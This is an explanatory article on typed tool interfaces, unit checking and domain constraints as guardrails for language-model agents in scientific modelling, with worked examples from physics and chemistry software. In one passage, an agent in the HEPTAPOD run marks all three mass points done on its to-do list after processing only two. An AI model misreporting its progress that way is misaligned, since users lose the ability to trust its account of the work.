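# Typed operations and built-in domain constraints as guardrails for automated scientific modelling, and their limits

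## What it means to restrict a modelling system to typed operations

In automated scientific modelling, software chooses the equations, parameter values and sequence of programs that a scientist would otherwise choose when describing or predicting a physical system. Some systems search for an equation that fits a set of measurements. Most recent ones run on a large language model, which reads a request in ordinary language, writes code, starts simulations and interprets their output. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as having four parts: a planner that breaks the problem into steps, a memory, a verifier that examines results, and an action space, meaning the programs, simulators and instruments through which the system acts.

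A modelling system restricted to typed operations can act on scientific software only through a curated set of operations, each of which accepts only declared kinds of input and enforces some of the rules of the science. A request to add a pressure to a temperature, or to run a simulation below absolute zero, then fails before any calculation starts.

### The basic terms

The ideal gas law, ρ = pM/(RT), gives the density of a gas from its pressure p and temperature T, where M is the molar mass of the gas and R is a constant. A function that takes p and T as plain numbers accepts any two numbers. For air at 101,325 pascals (ordinary atmospheric pressure) and 300 kelvin, it returns about 1.18 kilograms per cubic metre. If the two inputs are swapped, it returns about 0.00001 without an error message. If both inputs are pressures, it uses the second as the temperature and again returns a number.

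In a typed version, the programmer declares that the first input is a pressure and the second a temperature. These kinds of quantity are the inputs' types. The computer checks each value against the declared type and rejects a call with two pressures. This check works only if each value is labelled with its type, usually by a unit, because the bare number 200,000 could be a pressure or a temperature.

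An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling programs and reading their results. Its interface is the set of operations through which it may act on scientific software or instruments. An agent can use the density function as a tool, an operation that the model calls by naming it and filling in its arguments. The developer describes those arguments in a schema, a machine-readable list of their names, types and allowed values. *HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from particle physics, a tool that runs the collision simulator Pythia. Its schema lists the path of a configuration file, a whole number of events and an optional random seed. A plain-language description accompanies the schema to help the model decide when to use the tool.

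A value can fit its schema and still make no sense. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, write that a schema "constrains form, and nothing more". They call a test of content a value-level check, for example that a mass is not negative or that a collision conserves electric charge. Such a test enforces a domain constraint, a rule of the science that the developer has built into the system. (The distinction between schemas and value-level checks is not sharp in practice, since many developers write simple numerical ranges into the schema itself.) The density function might have two domain constraints: the temperature must be above absolute zero, and the pressure must be low enough for the ideal gas law to be a fair approximation. The conditions under which that approximation holds are the function's domain of validity.

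Menzo, Fleming and colleagues use "guardrail" to mean any programmed restriction on what an agent may do, which includes types, schemas and value-level checks.

### Why silent errors matter more than crashes

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort the mistakes of modelling agents by their effect. Their example is the time step in a simulation of moving atoms, which is the interval between one computed set of positions and the next. Suppose the user asks for 2 femtoseconds. Setting 1 femtosecond is a benign error, because it wastes computing time but still gives a sound result. Setting 10 femtoseconds is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. Setting 3 femtoseconds is a silent error, because the simulation finishes without an error message and produces plausible data with corrupted thermodynamics.

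When a script crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. A silent error leaves no trace in the output, and Park and colleagues note that only someone who inspects the simulation script will catch it. Such errors can be systematic. In one of their tests, a basic version of their agent wrote 100 scripts to measure how far lithium ions drift through a battery electrolyte. All 100 were syntactically correct, but in 99 of them the agent picked the wrong option for the analysis command, so the program subtracted the motion of the selected atoms instead of the motion of the whole system.

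Park and colleagues ran their full multi-agent system, Paimon, 30 times on the complete calculation. Of these runs, 22 were free of error, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none failed loudly. A single agent with the same knowledge and tools passed 17 times, failed silently 12 times and failed loudly once, although they caution that this was not the best a single agent could do.

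Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method that computes how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. Of 510 runs with a simple agent program, 146 ended with code that ran but was wrong, while nine hit a limit on time or text. This is partly because the program accepted a submission only if the agent's latest execution had finished without an error, so agents tended to fix crashes before submitting. The gap was smaller with OpenHands, a more general agent program, where 103 runs ended in wrong submissions and 83 hit a limit. The agents had usually tested their code before submitting it. When Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify the 249 wrong submissions, 28.5% were labelled as having tests that contained the same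 mistake as the code.

Agents are also poor at noticing that something has gone wrong. In *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, one agent wrote electrodynamics scripts that ran without error but produced no output. Agents in that position almost never traced the problem to its cause, and typically accepted the result as valid. People can miss such errors too. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations that couple several kinds of physics, points out that the choice of equations, solver settings or boundary conditions can produce a run that finishes normally with the wrong physics in it, and that a user may not know enough to notice. Silent errors also occur outside science. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), which examined bug reports on general agent software, found that they were the largest group of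 symptoms, with 108 reports.

A typed operation can expose an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the tool that starts the simulation limits the time step to 2 femtoseconds, it rejects a call with 3 femtoseconds and gives the reason. dos Reis and Dravid (2026) demonstrate this on a simulated electron microscope in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*. When told to tilt the sample stage to 95 degrees, an agent wrote a well-formed call with that angle. The server responded that the angle must not exceed 80 degrees and sent nothing to the microscope. The agent then reported the refusal and proposed an angle within the allowed range.

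### The permitted set and the trade-off

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalise the idea in *Mozi*, a system for drug discovery. At each step, the agent's state s consists of the conversation so far and the scientific files it has produced. The agent can write down a thought, call a tool with particular parameters, or stop, and A is the set of all such actions. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. An ordinary agent can choose any action in A. In *Mozi*, a set of hard constraints C defines a smaller set, A_valid ⊂ A, and the system must keep the agent's choices inside A_valid without severely limiting the flexibility of the model's reasoning.

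The last condition hides the difficulty, which two more sets bring out. Let M be the actions that make physical sense, and N the actions that the problem at hand needs, all of which lie in M. The designer has two aims:

- A_valid ⊆ M, so that nothing meaningless gets through;
- N ⊆ A_valid, so that nothing necessary is missing.

Setting A_valid equal to M would satisfy both aims, but nobody can write down M exactly for a realistic science, because whether an action makes sense depends on the circumstances. A time step of 3 femtoseconds ruins one simulation but may work well in another whose atoms are heavier and move more slowly. A fixed ceiling of 2 femtoseconds protects the first simulation but blocks a useful setting in the second. The designer also has to choose the operations before knowing every problem that users will bring, so N is partly a guess. Widening A_valid makes it more likely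 to contain N but also lets in more meaningless actions. Any part of N outside A_valid is a coverage gap, meaning physics that the problem needs but the interface cannot express.

A designer can soften the trade-off by letting A_valid depend on the state. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) does this for quantum chemistry. It lays out the possible calculations as a graph in which arrows mark the permitted next steps. For instance, after the software has found the stable shape of a molecule, the model may choose to compute the molecule's vibrations. The software checks the inputs of the chosen step before running it. The data type for a molecule also checks that the molecule's electric charge and spin multiplicity (a number that reflects its unpaired electrons) are physically possible. The model still chooses at each step from a short list, which changes as the work proceeds.

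### Four kinds of interface

Systems vary widely in how much of A they leave open. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues surveyed the agents that physicists have built for particle physics and grouped them by the interface each one uses.

In free-form systems, the agent writes its own code and commands. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, JFC, which gives the coding agent Claude Code a goal, such as measuring how often colliding particles form a Z boson that decays into hadrons. The agent decides without a template how to select events, estimate backgrounds and treat uncertainties. JFC prescribes phases of work and a review after each, but it does not restrict the scientific operations the agent can use.

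Structured-handoff systems also let the agent write free code, but they fix the format of what passes from one stage to the next. In *AgentRivet* (Costa, Doglioni and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads a published measurement and fills in a structured summary, which the software checks against a schema. A second agent then writes C++ code from the summary. The schema check does not cover the physics in that code. For one measurement of the shapes of collision events, all the generated programs compiled, but all three language models wrote code that computed one of the four observables incorrectly, because the published definition was ambiguous.

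With a fixed backend, the agent writes only the input for established software, such as a configuration file or a program in a small special-purpose language. HepScript (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one such language, for the BESIII experiment in Beijing. The agent states which particles to select and which distributions to fit, and a processor translates this into the experiment's own code. Jiao and colleagues describe the grammar as a guardrail, but it also limits which analyses the agent can write. They began their evaluation with 50 published papers and dropped those whose methods the language could not express, which left 45.

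Tool-constrained systems give the agent a library of operations it can call. GRACE (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) designs particle detectors with eight registered tools that take typed inputs, and its geometry tool can build three basic detector shapes. A separate verifier checks for results that break physical rules, such as more light detected than the simulation produced. *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* (2026) describes another such system, in which the language model leaves the central equations of a particle theory entirely to a symbolic algebra program.

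Menzo, Fleming and colleagues further divide the tool-constrained systems by when the schema takes effect. Systems that are valid by rejection check calls after the model has written them and refuse those that break the schema, while systems that are valid by construction prevent the model from writing such calls.

| Interface | What the agent writes | What the developers fix | Example | Entries |
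|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Any code or command | No scientific operations | JFC | 12 |
| Structured handoff | Any code, plus intermediate results in a set format | The format between stages | AgentRivet | 7 |
| Fixed backend | Input for existing software | The software that does the calculation | HepScript | 4 |
| Tool-constrained, valid by rejection | Tool calls | The operations, with a check after writing | GRACE | 6 |
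| Tool-constrained, valid by construction | Tool calls | The operations, with a limit on what the model can write | HEPTAPOD | 2 |

The survey has 31 entries, with HEPTAPOD appearing twice for two different toolkits. In 19, the free-form and structured-handoff systems, the agent writes the scientific operations itself, so somebody has to check each new piece of code for correct physics. In the other 12, the developers can validate the operations beforehand, so somebody only has to check that the agent called, configured and combined them properly.

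The groups overlap more than the table suggests. One of GRACE's eight tools runs Python scripts for analysis, so GRACE still allows some free-form code. Menzo, Roman and colleagues state that HEPTAPOD, in the bottom row, checks calls afterwards and does not rely on limiting what the model can write, so that it can work with any model provider. By that description, it belongs at least partly in the row above. The counts cover one field and record what physicists have built, not how well it works.

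### Correctness, permission and content

Other restrictions on agents can look like typing but serve a different purpose. Cao and colleagues define two sorts of constraint in C. Parameter validity concerns whether a call is valid for the tool, for instance whether it names a protein chain in the required format. Role-based permission concerns which agents may take which actions. For instance, an agent that searches the literature should not be able to start resource-intensive simulations or overwrite experimental data. Mozi enforces permissions by removing tools from an agent's list. Both sorts shrink A_valid, but a supervisor can grant a missing permission, while approval cannot make a density computed from two pressures meaningful.

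dos Reis and Dravid draw the same line for microscopes. They place schema validation at the bottom of four levels, below hardware interlocks, approval by a human operator, and the facility's policies and permissions. They call what the schema provides "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". An exposure within the allowed range passes the schema and may still damage a delicate sample. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for the X-ray beamlines of synchrotrons, keeps a similar separation. Its tool schemas include permissible ranges, access control is a separate function, and the agent with its tools lies outside the systems that protect equipment and people.

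Content filters, by contrast, examine the subject of a request or an answer and block material such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A filter can block a request to compute a nerve agent's properties even if all the units and arguments are valid. It would allow a harmless question about air that gives two pressures, although the type check would reject it.

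## Units and dimensions as types

Physicists checked the units of their equations by hand long before computers existed. A program can do the same by treating each unit as a type. This is the best-understood kind of typed operation.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

A dimension is a kind of measurable quantity, such as length. A unit is a fixed amount of it, such as the metre or the foot. The International System of Units has seven base dimensions, but most of mechanics needs only mass, length and time. Every other mechanical dimension is a product of powers of these three, so a program can store it as a list of exponents, called a vector. In the order (mass, length, time), velocity is (0, 1, −1), acceleration is (0, 1, −2), force is (1, 1, −2) and energy is (1, 2, −2).

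*Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026) describes a compiler that adds two quantities' vectors of dimension exponents when a program multiplies the quantities. Division subtracts the vectors, and squaring doubles every exponent. Addition, subtraction and comparison require equal vectors. Functions such as the exponential accept only a pure number, whose vector is (0, 0, 0), because the exponential of x is the sum 1 + x + x²/2 + …, whose terms have equal dimensions only if x has none.

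Some checkers compare dimensions and others compare units. Metres and feet have the same dimension, so a dimension check lets a program add them, and the software must then convert one to the other. A unit check rejects the addition until the programmer writes the conversion. Allen (2026) uses the stricter unit check in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*.

### A worked example

Contrastin, Orchard and colleagues (2015), in *Units-of-measure Correctness in Fortran Programs*, introduce CamFort, a checker for the language in which much established scientific software is written. Their example computes the energy of a falling object with mass m = 3 kg, height h = 4.2 m and speed v = 4 m/s. The formula is E = mgh + ½mv², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The vectors of the two terms are:

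- mgh: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, −2)
- ½mv²: (0, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, −1) = (1, 2, −2)

They match, so the addition is legal, and the program returns 148 joules.

Suppose the programmer forgets to square the speed. The second term then has dimensions (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, −1), the dimensions of momentum. An ordinary Fortran compiler accepts this, and the program returns about 130 joules. CamFort reports that it cannot match kg m²/s² with kg m/s. It points to the line with the addition, two lines after the mistake, because the programmer had not declared a unit for the kinetic energy and multiplying a mass by a speed is not wrong in itself. If the programmer had declared that variable in joules, CamFort could have flagged the faulty line.

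### Inferring units

Few programmers would label every variable with its unit. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy worked out how a compiler can infer most of the units, and Microsoft built his system into its language F# in 2008. The compiler assigns an unknown unit to each unlabelled quantity, uses the program's arithmetic to write equations for these unknowns, and solves them.

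In Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* (2008), Kennedy calculates how fast he would hit the ground after jumping from his window. He labels the height and the acceleration with their units, and the compiler infers that the result is in metres per second. The compiler can also infer the units of a function's inputs from its body. The tutorial site F# for Fun and Profit defines a function that adds 3 feet to its input. Since addition needs equal units, the compiler infers that the input must be in feet and rejects a call with 1 inch or a 1 with no unit.

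With more unknown units, the compiler has to solve a set of linear equations. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) uses the example of the height of a thrown object, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. The programmer declares units for x, v₀ and a, but not for the time t or the starting height x₀. Let (p, q) be the exponents of length and time in the unit of t. The term v₀t must have the same unit as x, so (1, −1) + (p, q) = (1, 0), which gives (p, q) = (0, 1), or seconds. The starting height must be in metres, like x. The term ½at² also comes out in metres, so the declared unit of a is consistent with the others.

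Some functions are polymorphic in units, meaning that they accept any unit. A squaring function, for example, takes a value in any unit a and returns one in a², so it turns metres into square metres. Kennedy (1997) proved in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* that the behaviour of programs in a type system that allows such functions does not depend on the choice of units. Take a function f that accepts any unit and returns the same unit. Switching to a unit k times smaller multiplies the input by k, and must multiply the output by k as well, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Setting x = 1 gives f(k) = k·f(1). For positive inputs, then, f can only multiply by a constant, and this follows from its type alone.

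Conversion does not fit this theory, because a function that turns metres into feet depends on how long a metre is. In F#, the programmer writes each conversion factor by hand as a labelled constant. Muranushi and Eisenberg (2014) show in *Experience Report* that F# accepts 10 grams per kilogram as readily as the correct 1,000. Allen's system adds conversion to the theory and checks the declared factors against each other, so it catches a wrong factor only if that factor contradicts the others. Suppose someone declares that a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 metres, then mistypes a yard as 0.9 metres. The first two declarations make a yard 0.9144 metres, so the checker rejects the declarations.

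### Checking before or during a run

F# and CamFort check units statically, before a program runs. Contrastin and colleagues contrast them with dynamic checkers such as Pint, a Python library that attaches a unit to each value and checks operations as the program carries them out. A static check covers every path the program could take, including those no test has exercised, and adds no work at run time. Pint's checks slow the program, and they catch a mistake in a rarely used branch only when a run reaches it, possibly hours into a simulation.

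A dynamic checker has the advantage of keeping each value's unit while the program runs, so the program can read a number and its unit from a file and check them immediately. F# cannot do this by itself because, according to Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*, its units do not persist at run time, leaving only ordinary numbers.

### What checkers have found in scientific code

Unit errors are fairly common in working software. Allen cites a 2017 study in which an automatic detector found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems.

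*Osprey* (Jiang and Su, 2006) is a static checker for C. It turns each constraint into eight linear equations, one for each of the seven base dimensions and one for the conversion factor, and solves them by Gaussian elimination. It found two previously unknown errors in real mechanical engineering programs. The first was an assignment of a length to an angle, which the developers' tests had missed because the number happened to be close to the correct one. The second was a call that passed an angle and an angular velocity in the wrong order, which the developers had tested with random values. Osprey also found that a test program from another tool converted miles to metres with a factor of 1,682 instead of about 1,609.

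Osprey produced 51 reports on seven programs, of which six were genuine, 31 resulted from other reports and 14 were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from programmers reusing one variable for quantities with different units, or storing different units in one array. Jiang and Su had to add labels amounting to between 2% and 11% of the words in a program, with lower shares in larger programs.

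CamFort needs labels on roughly 18% of a program's variables, by Contrastin and colleagues' estimate, and infers the rest. Danish, Orchard and Rice tried a later version on three files from the Weather Research and Forecasting model, a widely used program with over half a million lines of Fortran:

- In a chemistry file, 18 labels led them to an equation that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, an error of a factor of a trillion.
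- In an ocean file, 25 labels exposed a contradiction in the units of intermediate wind-speed values.
- In a file on water vapour, 28 labels produced a warning about mixing kelvin and degrees Celsius. The code was correct, because it used only temperature differences, which are equal on both scales.

Muranushi and Eisenberg tested the method in new research by writing an astrophysics paper, on lightning in the discs where planets form, as a Haskell program that did the calculations, drew the plots and generated the text. The final version had 2,462 lines, and rewriting it from an older units library took five working days. Their newer library tracks dimensions separately from units, so a programmer can require that an input be a length without fixing its unit, which F# cannot express. They do not count the errors that the checks caught, so their report is better evidence that the method is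 feasible than that it is beneficial. They call some of the library's error messages "horrific", and one was so obscure that even the library's designers could not easily work out the fix.

Despite such results, few scientists use unit checkers. Danish, Allamanis and colleagues, in *Learning units-of-measure from scientific code* (2019), report that many CamFort users find even partial labelling a burden.

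### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known unit error, on NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, shows that a checker has to cover the files programs exchange. During its flight to Mars, the orbiter regularly fired its thrusters to slow its spinning reaction wheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. A ground program, SM_FORCES, calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigation software. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45.

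The firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigation team expected, so the small errors added up. The team had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Later estimates put the closest approach at 57 kilometres, and the orbiter could not survive below about 80. NASA lost contact on 23 September 1999.

Kennedy writes that unit labels and static checking would in all likelihood have prevented the accident, but that depends on where the engineers put the labels. Neither a program that computes consistently in pounds and seconds nor one that computes consistently in newtons and seconds contains a unit error. The mismatch was in the file passed between them, which held numbers without units. Checking the file's dimensions would not have helped, since pound-seconds and newton-seconds both have the dimension vector (1, 1, −1). To catch the error, someone had to declare newton-seconds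 where SM_FORCES wrote its output, or store the unit in the file and have the navigation software check it.

The specification stated the correct unit, but nothing enforced it automatically. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. They also noted that the spacecraft calculated the velocity changes correctly and transmitted them to Earth. An early comparison with the tracking data, they wrote, might have revealed the problem.

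### Unit errors in code written by language models

An agent creates a similar boundary each time it carries numbers from one program to another. For example, scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates moving atoms, choose a system of units once and then give every number without a unit. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) found that language models frequently gave a projectile's velocity as 2000, apparently meaning metres per second, in scripts whose setting required ångströms per picosecond. The correct number was 20, so the projectile was a hundred times too fast.

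*Text2Model* (2025), which used language models to write simulations of chemical reactors, distinguishes two kinds of unit error. A unit checker can catch a unit conflict, such as mixing joules and calories in one equation. A conversion error occurs when the model miscalculates a value while converting it from the user's request into standard units. A checker can't detect this error if the model labels the wrong number with the right unit.

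Written warnings about units are a weak substitute for automatic checks. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a spacecraft-trajectory problem and a prompt telling them to keep units consistent across software libraries. Inconsistent units were still among the main reasons the agents failed, and no attempt passed the official validator. The strongest models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, are now well behind the best, so the failure rate is little evidence of how current agents would do.

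Units written in plain text can also be wrong, and so mislead a model that follows them. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific programming test, found a task description that gave the units of a result as inverse square ångströms when they should have been square ångströms.

### What unit checks cannot catch

A unit check tests whether a calculation is consistent with its labels. Many wrong calculations are:

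- Pure numbers have no effect on the vectors. If the programmer drops the ½ from ½mv², the falling object's energy rises from 148 to 172 joules and the check still passes.
- Signs have no effect either. Danish, Orchard and Rice mention a flipped minus sign that led to retractions from leading journals.
- A velocity relative to the Earth and one relative to the Sun are both in metres per second, so a checker allows a program to confuse the two reference frames.
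- Torque and energy share the vector (1, 2, −2), although adding them makes no sense. Angles in radians count as pure numbers. Osprey caught the swapped angle and angular velocity because their units differ, but it would have missed two swapped angles.
- Temperature scales with different zero points need an offset as well as a factor. Jiang and Su suggest that people verify such conversions by hand. Their own formula for turning Fahrenheit into kelvin adds 273.16, where the correct offset is 273.15.

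A unit label can also be wrong when a value is first entered. Muranushi and Eisenberg illustrate their library by calculating the force between two argon atoms 4 ångströms apart. They enter the distance as 4 × 10⁻⁸ metres, but the correct value is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres. They make the same mistake with the other length in the formula. The units in the calculation are still consistent, but the printed force is a hundred times too small.

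Designers can close some of these gaps with finer types. A library that lets users declare new dimensions could treat torque and energy as different kinds, or give each reference frame its own type. This requires more labels, and explicit conversions wherever the physics connects the two kinds, as when a torque acting through an angle does work. The choice of units can also weaken the check. Particle physicists often set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1, which, as *CORSIKA 8* (2026) notes, removes two dimensions. Mass and energy then have the same type, and so do length and time. CORSIKA 8, which simulates particle showers, keeps ordinary units for large-scale quantities and converts in the few places where it uses both systems.

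Refining the labels cannot establish that an equation is the right one. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of F − ma, the difference between a force and a mass times an acceleration. A compiler accepts this expression and rejects it if a velocity replaces the acceleration, but interpreting the result as a physical discrepancy requires further evidence about the law and the numerical error. The ideal gas law and the classical formula for black-body radiation both have consistent units, but the first is badly wrong at some pressures and the second at high frequencies. A program that searches for equations can use units to discard inconsistent candidates, but it needs data or other constraints to choose among the rest.

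## How a typed tool call is written, checked and run

A unit check works on a program that already exists, but an agent's tool call starts as text that a language model writes piece by piece. Other software turns that text into a calculation, and can check the call while the model is writing it, before the calculation starts, or after it ends.

### One call through HEPTAPOD

Menzo and colleagues demonstrate their toolkit HEPTAPOD on a simulated search for leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that decay into a quark and a lepton such as an electron. The agent has to simulate collisions that produce pairs of leptoquarks with an assumed mass of 1, 1.5 or 2 teraelectronvolts, then recover that mass from the decay products. The agent relies mainly on three established programs. FeynRules translates the theory into a standard format, MadGraph generates the collisions, and Pythia simulates how each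 quark turns into a narrow spray of particles, called a jet.

With every request to the model, HEPTAPOD sends each tool's schema and a plain-language description of what the tool does, what its fields mean and how to read its output. The model therefore does not have to rely on earlier parts of the conversation for these details. For example, to run Pythia after MadGraph has finished, the model writes a call that includes the paths of Pythia's configuration file and MadGraph's collision file.

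The model fills in only the runtime fields, which cover scientific and programming choices. HEPTAPOD fills in the state fields, such as the locations of the workspace and installed programs. The model never reads the state fields, so it cannot mistype them.

HEPTAPOD then checks the types with Pydantic, a Python library that builds an object from the supplied values and fails if a value has the wrong type. If the model writes "many" where the number of events belongs, HEPTAPOD returns an error and Pythia does not start. If the types are right, the tool runs Pythia outside the language model. The tool replaces a placeholder in the configuration file with the path of the collision file, so the agent does not have to edit the configuration file.

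When Pythia finishes, the tool returns a short record in a fixed format. In the published example, the record contains a status of "ok", the locations of the output files, and counts of 10,000 accepted events and zero failed ones. The events stay on disk because they are too much data for the model to handle. HEPTAPOD stores them as readable text with one event per line, so the agent can open a few and check for oddities such as an implausible number of particles.

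Failures also come back in a fixed format. Ordinary code around each program, not a language model, detects a crash or a missing input and writes a brief message that names the problem and, where useful, the offending field or the log file. The language model receives this message at its next step and chooses what to do.

In the leptoquark run, an error message led the agent, which used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, to fix a step it had missed. The agent had to group the particles into jets for each of the three masses. It did so for only two but ticked off all three on its to-do list. When it later tried to select the most energetic jets for the third mass, the tool returned an error because the input file did not exist. The agent went back, grouped the missing jets and finished the analysis. The error came from the tool's own check that its input existed. The type check had not caught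 the mistake because the path of a missing file is still a well-formed path.

In the same example, much of the physics lies outside the schema. The Pythia tool's schema covers the path of the configuration file but not the beam energies and physics settings in it. A user can tell the agent to compare the files, for example to confirm that Pythia and MadGraph assume the same beams, but Menzo and colleagues leave a dedicated tool for this to future work. The results can also omit information. In the published transcript, MadGraph's tool returns a cross-section (a measure of how often a process occurs) of about 0.10 for the lightest leptoquark, without a unit. MadGraph gives cross-sections in picobarns, but the agent's closing table has a column for cross-sections in millibarns, a unit a billion times larger.

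Menzo and colleagues reserve tools in HEPTAPOD for operations that recur across analyses, have stable inputs and outputs, wrap external programs, or must give identical results every time. They also want a reader to be able to judge a call without reading code. For other operations, the agent writes Python. In the leptoquark run, it wrote its own code for the final histogram because nobody could know in advance what the plot should look like. Such code carries what they call a "verification debt", since someone has to check it again on each run.

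### Rejecting a malformed call or preventing it

HEPTAPOD checks the types in each call after the model has written it, and rejects the call if they are invalid. In their survey of particle-physics agents, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues note that this method is simple and works with any model provider, but each rejected call wastes a turn.

The alternative, valid by construction, acts while the model is writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to these probabilities. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Diagrammatica*, describe how some providers use constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add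 up to one. If p(x) is the original probability of token x, and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

- p(x)/Z if x is allowed;
- 0 if it is not.

Suppose a field accepts only the values "scalar", "pseudoscalar" and "vector". Without constraints, the model would write "scalar" with probability 0.5, "higgs" with 0.3 and "pseudoscalar" with 0.2. (For simplicity, each word is a single token here.) Constrained decoding removes "higgs", so the remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.7. Dividing by Z raises "scalar" to 0.71 and "pseudoscalar" to 0.29.

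The call is now certain to be well formed, but it may be less accurate. The Higgs boson is a scalar, so "scalar" is probably the right replacement for "higgs". Constrained decoding doesn't take this into account. It redistributes the 0.3 in proportion to the probabilities of the allowed values, so some of it goes to "pseudoscalar". Under validity by rejection, the model would have written "higgs", received an error and could then have corrected the call. Constrained decoding saves a turn but removes that feedback.

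It also cannot replace later checks, because the allowed tokens come from the schema, which can require a file path but cannot ensure that the file exists. The missing jets in the leptoquark run would have caused the same error under either method.

HEPTAPOD's own paper, from July 2026, says that the toolkit does not rely on constrained decoding, but the survey, from September, lists it as valid by construction. The five people who wrote the survey also worked on HEPTAPOD, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the difference. The survey says that constrained decoding works only "when supported by the inference provider", so the two descriptions could both be true of different set-ups. In the toolkit's benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B sometimes wrote malformed calls even with HEPTAPOD's tools, which full constrained decoding would have prevented. This suggests that calls were valid by rejection,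 at least with that model. HEPTAPOD is therefore best described as valid by rejection, with some providers also supplying validity by construction.

### Checking whether the values make sense

A schema can require a molecule's charge to be a whole number, but most whole numbers are wrong for any given molecule. Value-level checks address this by applying rules from the relevant science.

In *El Agente Gráfico*, the quantum chemistry system of Bai and colleagues, the data type for a molecule checks whether its charge and spin multiplicity are physically possible. The basic rule is that the multiplicity must be odd if the molecule has an even number of electrons, and even if it has an odd number. This is because the multiplicity is one more than the number of unpaired electrons, which is even exactly when the total number of electrons is even.

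Bai and colleagues asked their agent to explain the electrochemistry of diphenyl disulfide, and the agent itself chose which species to model and their spin states. The neutral molecule has 114 electrons, so it can be a singlet (multiplicity 1), with all electrons paired. Adding one electron gives an ion with 115, which must have an even multiplicity, in the simplest case a doublet (multiplicity 2). The electron count therefore rules out modelling the ion as a singlet, but it doesn't determine whether the ion is the right species to study, or whether the neutral molecule should be a singlet or a triplet (multiplicity 3), since 114 electrons allow both.

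Diagrammatica, an extension of HEPTAPOD for calculations in particle theory, has similar checks for Feynman diagrams. These are drawings in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet, called vertices, stand for interactions. Before its tools for rough estimates accept a diagram, they count its parts. If a diagram has E external lines (the particles that go in and come out) and V vertices with n lines each, the number of internal lines must be

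I = (nV − E)/2

because each internal line uses up two line ends and each external line uses up one. For a Higgs boson that decays into two particles at a single vertex, V = 1, n = 3 and E = 3, so I = 0. For an electron and a positron that turn into two muons through a Z boson, V = 2, n = 3 and E = 4, so I = 1, which is the Z boson. A diagram that lists two internal particles for this process fails the check.

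The tools also check that quantities such as electric charge are conserved, that particles like electrons and quarks appear in pairs, and that the decaying particle is heavier than its products combined. For example, a Higgs boson, with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), can decay into two bottom quarks (2.79 GeV each in Diagrammatica's example) but not into two top quarks (about 173 GeV each). Menzo and colleagues describe these checks only for the estimates, not for Diagrammatica's exact calculations.

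Some rules apply to a combination of values, each of which is acceptable on its own. The model-building program in *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* lets a user add new particles to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Certain sums over all the particles in a theory must be zero, or the theory is mathematically inconsistent. The program calculates five of these sums and reports any that are not zero. It may also suggest extra particles that would make them zero, but the paper warns that this is only one of many possible repairs.

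A combination can also be wrong because two inputs do not belong together. Bai and colleagues had agents write a workflow that compares the surface areas of porous crystals reported in articles with areas calculated from crystal-structure files. During development, one agent found files with swapped contents and added a test that each file matches the material in its article. The test later blocked a similar mismatch in papers not used during development. The mismatched files were valid and would have produced surface areas, but for the wrong materials.

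#### Checks on results

The checks above all act on inputs, whereas GRACE, the detector-design agent of Hill and Ryoo, checks simulation results against textbook physics. One of its rules is that random fluctuations limit the relative precision of a detector's energy measurement to about 1/√N, where N is the average number of photons recorded. In GRACE's simulation of the dark-matter detector DarkSide-50, an energy deposit of one megaelectronvolt (MeV) produced about 1,479 recorded photons, so the limit was 1/√1479, or 2.60%. The simulated precision was 2.58%, with an uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points, which is consistent with the limit. A much smaller value, such as 1%, would have pointed to a mistake.

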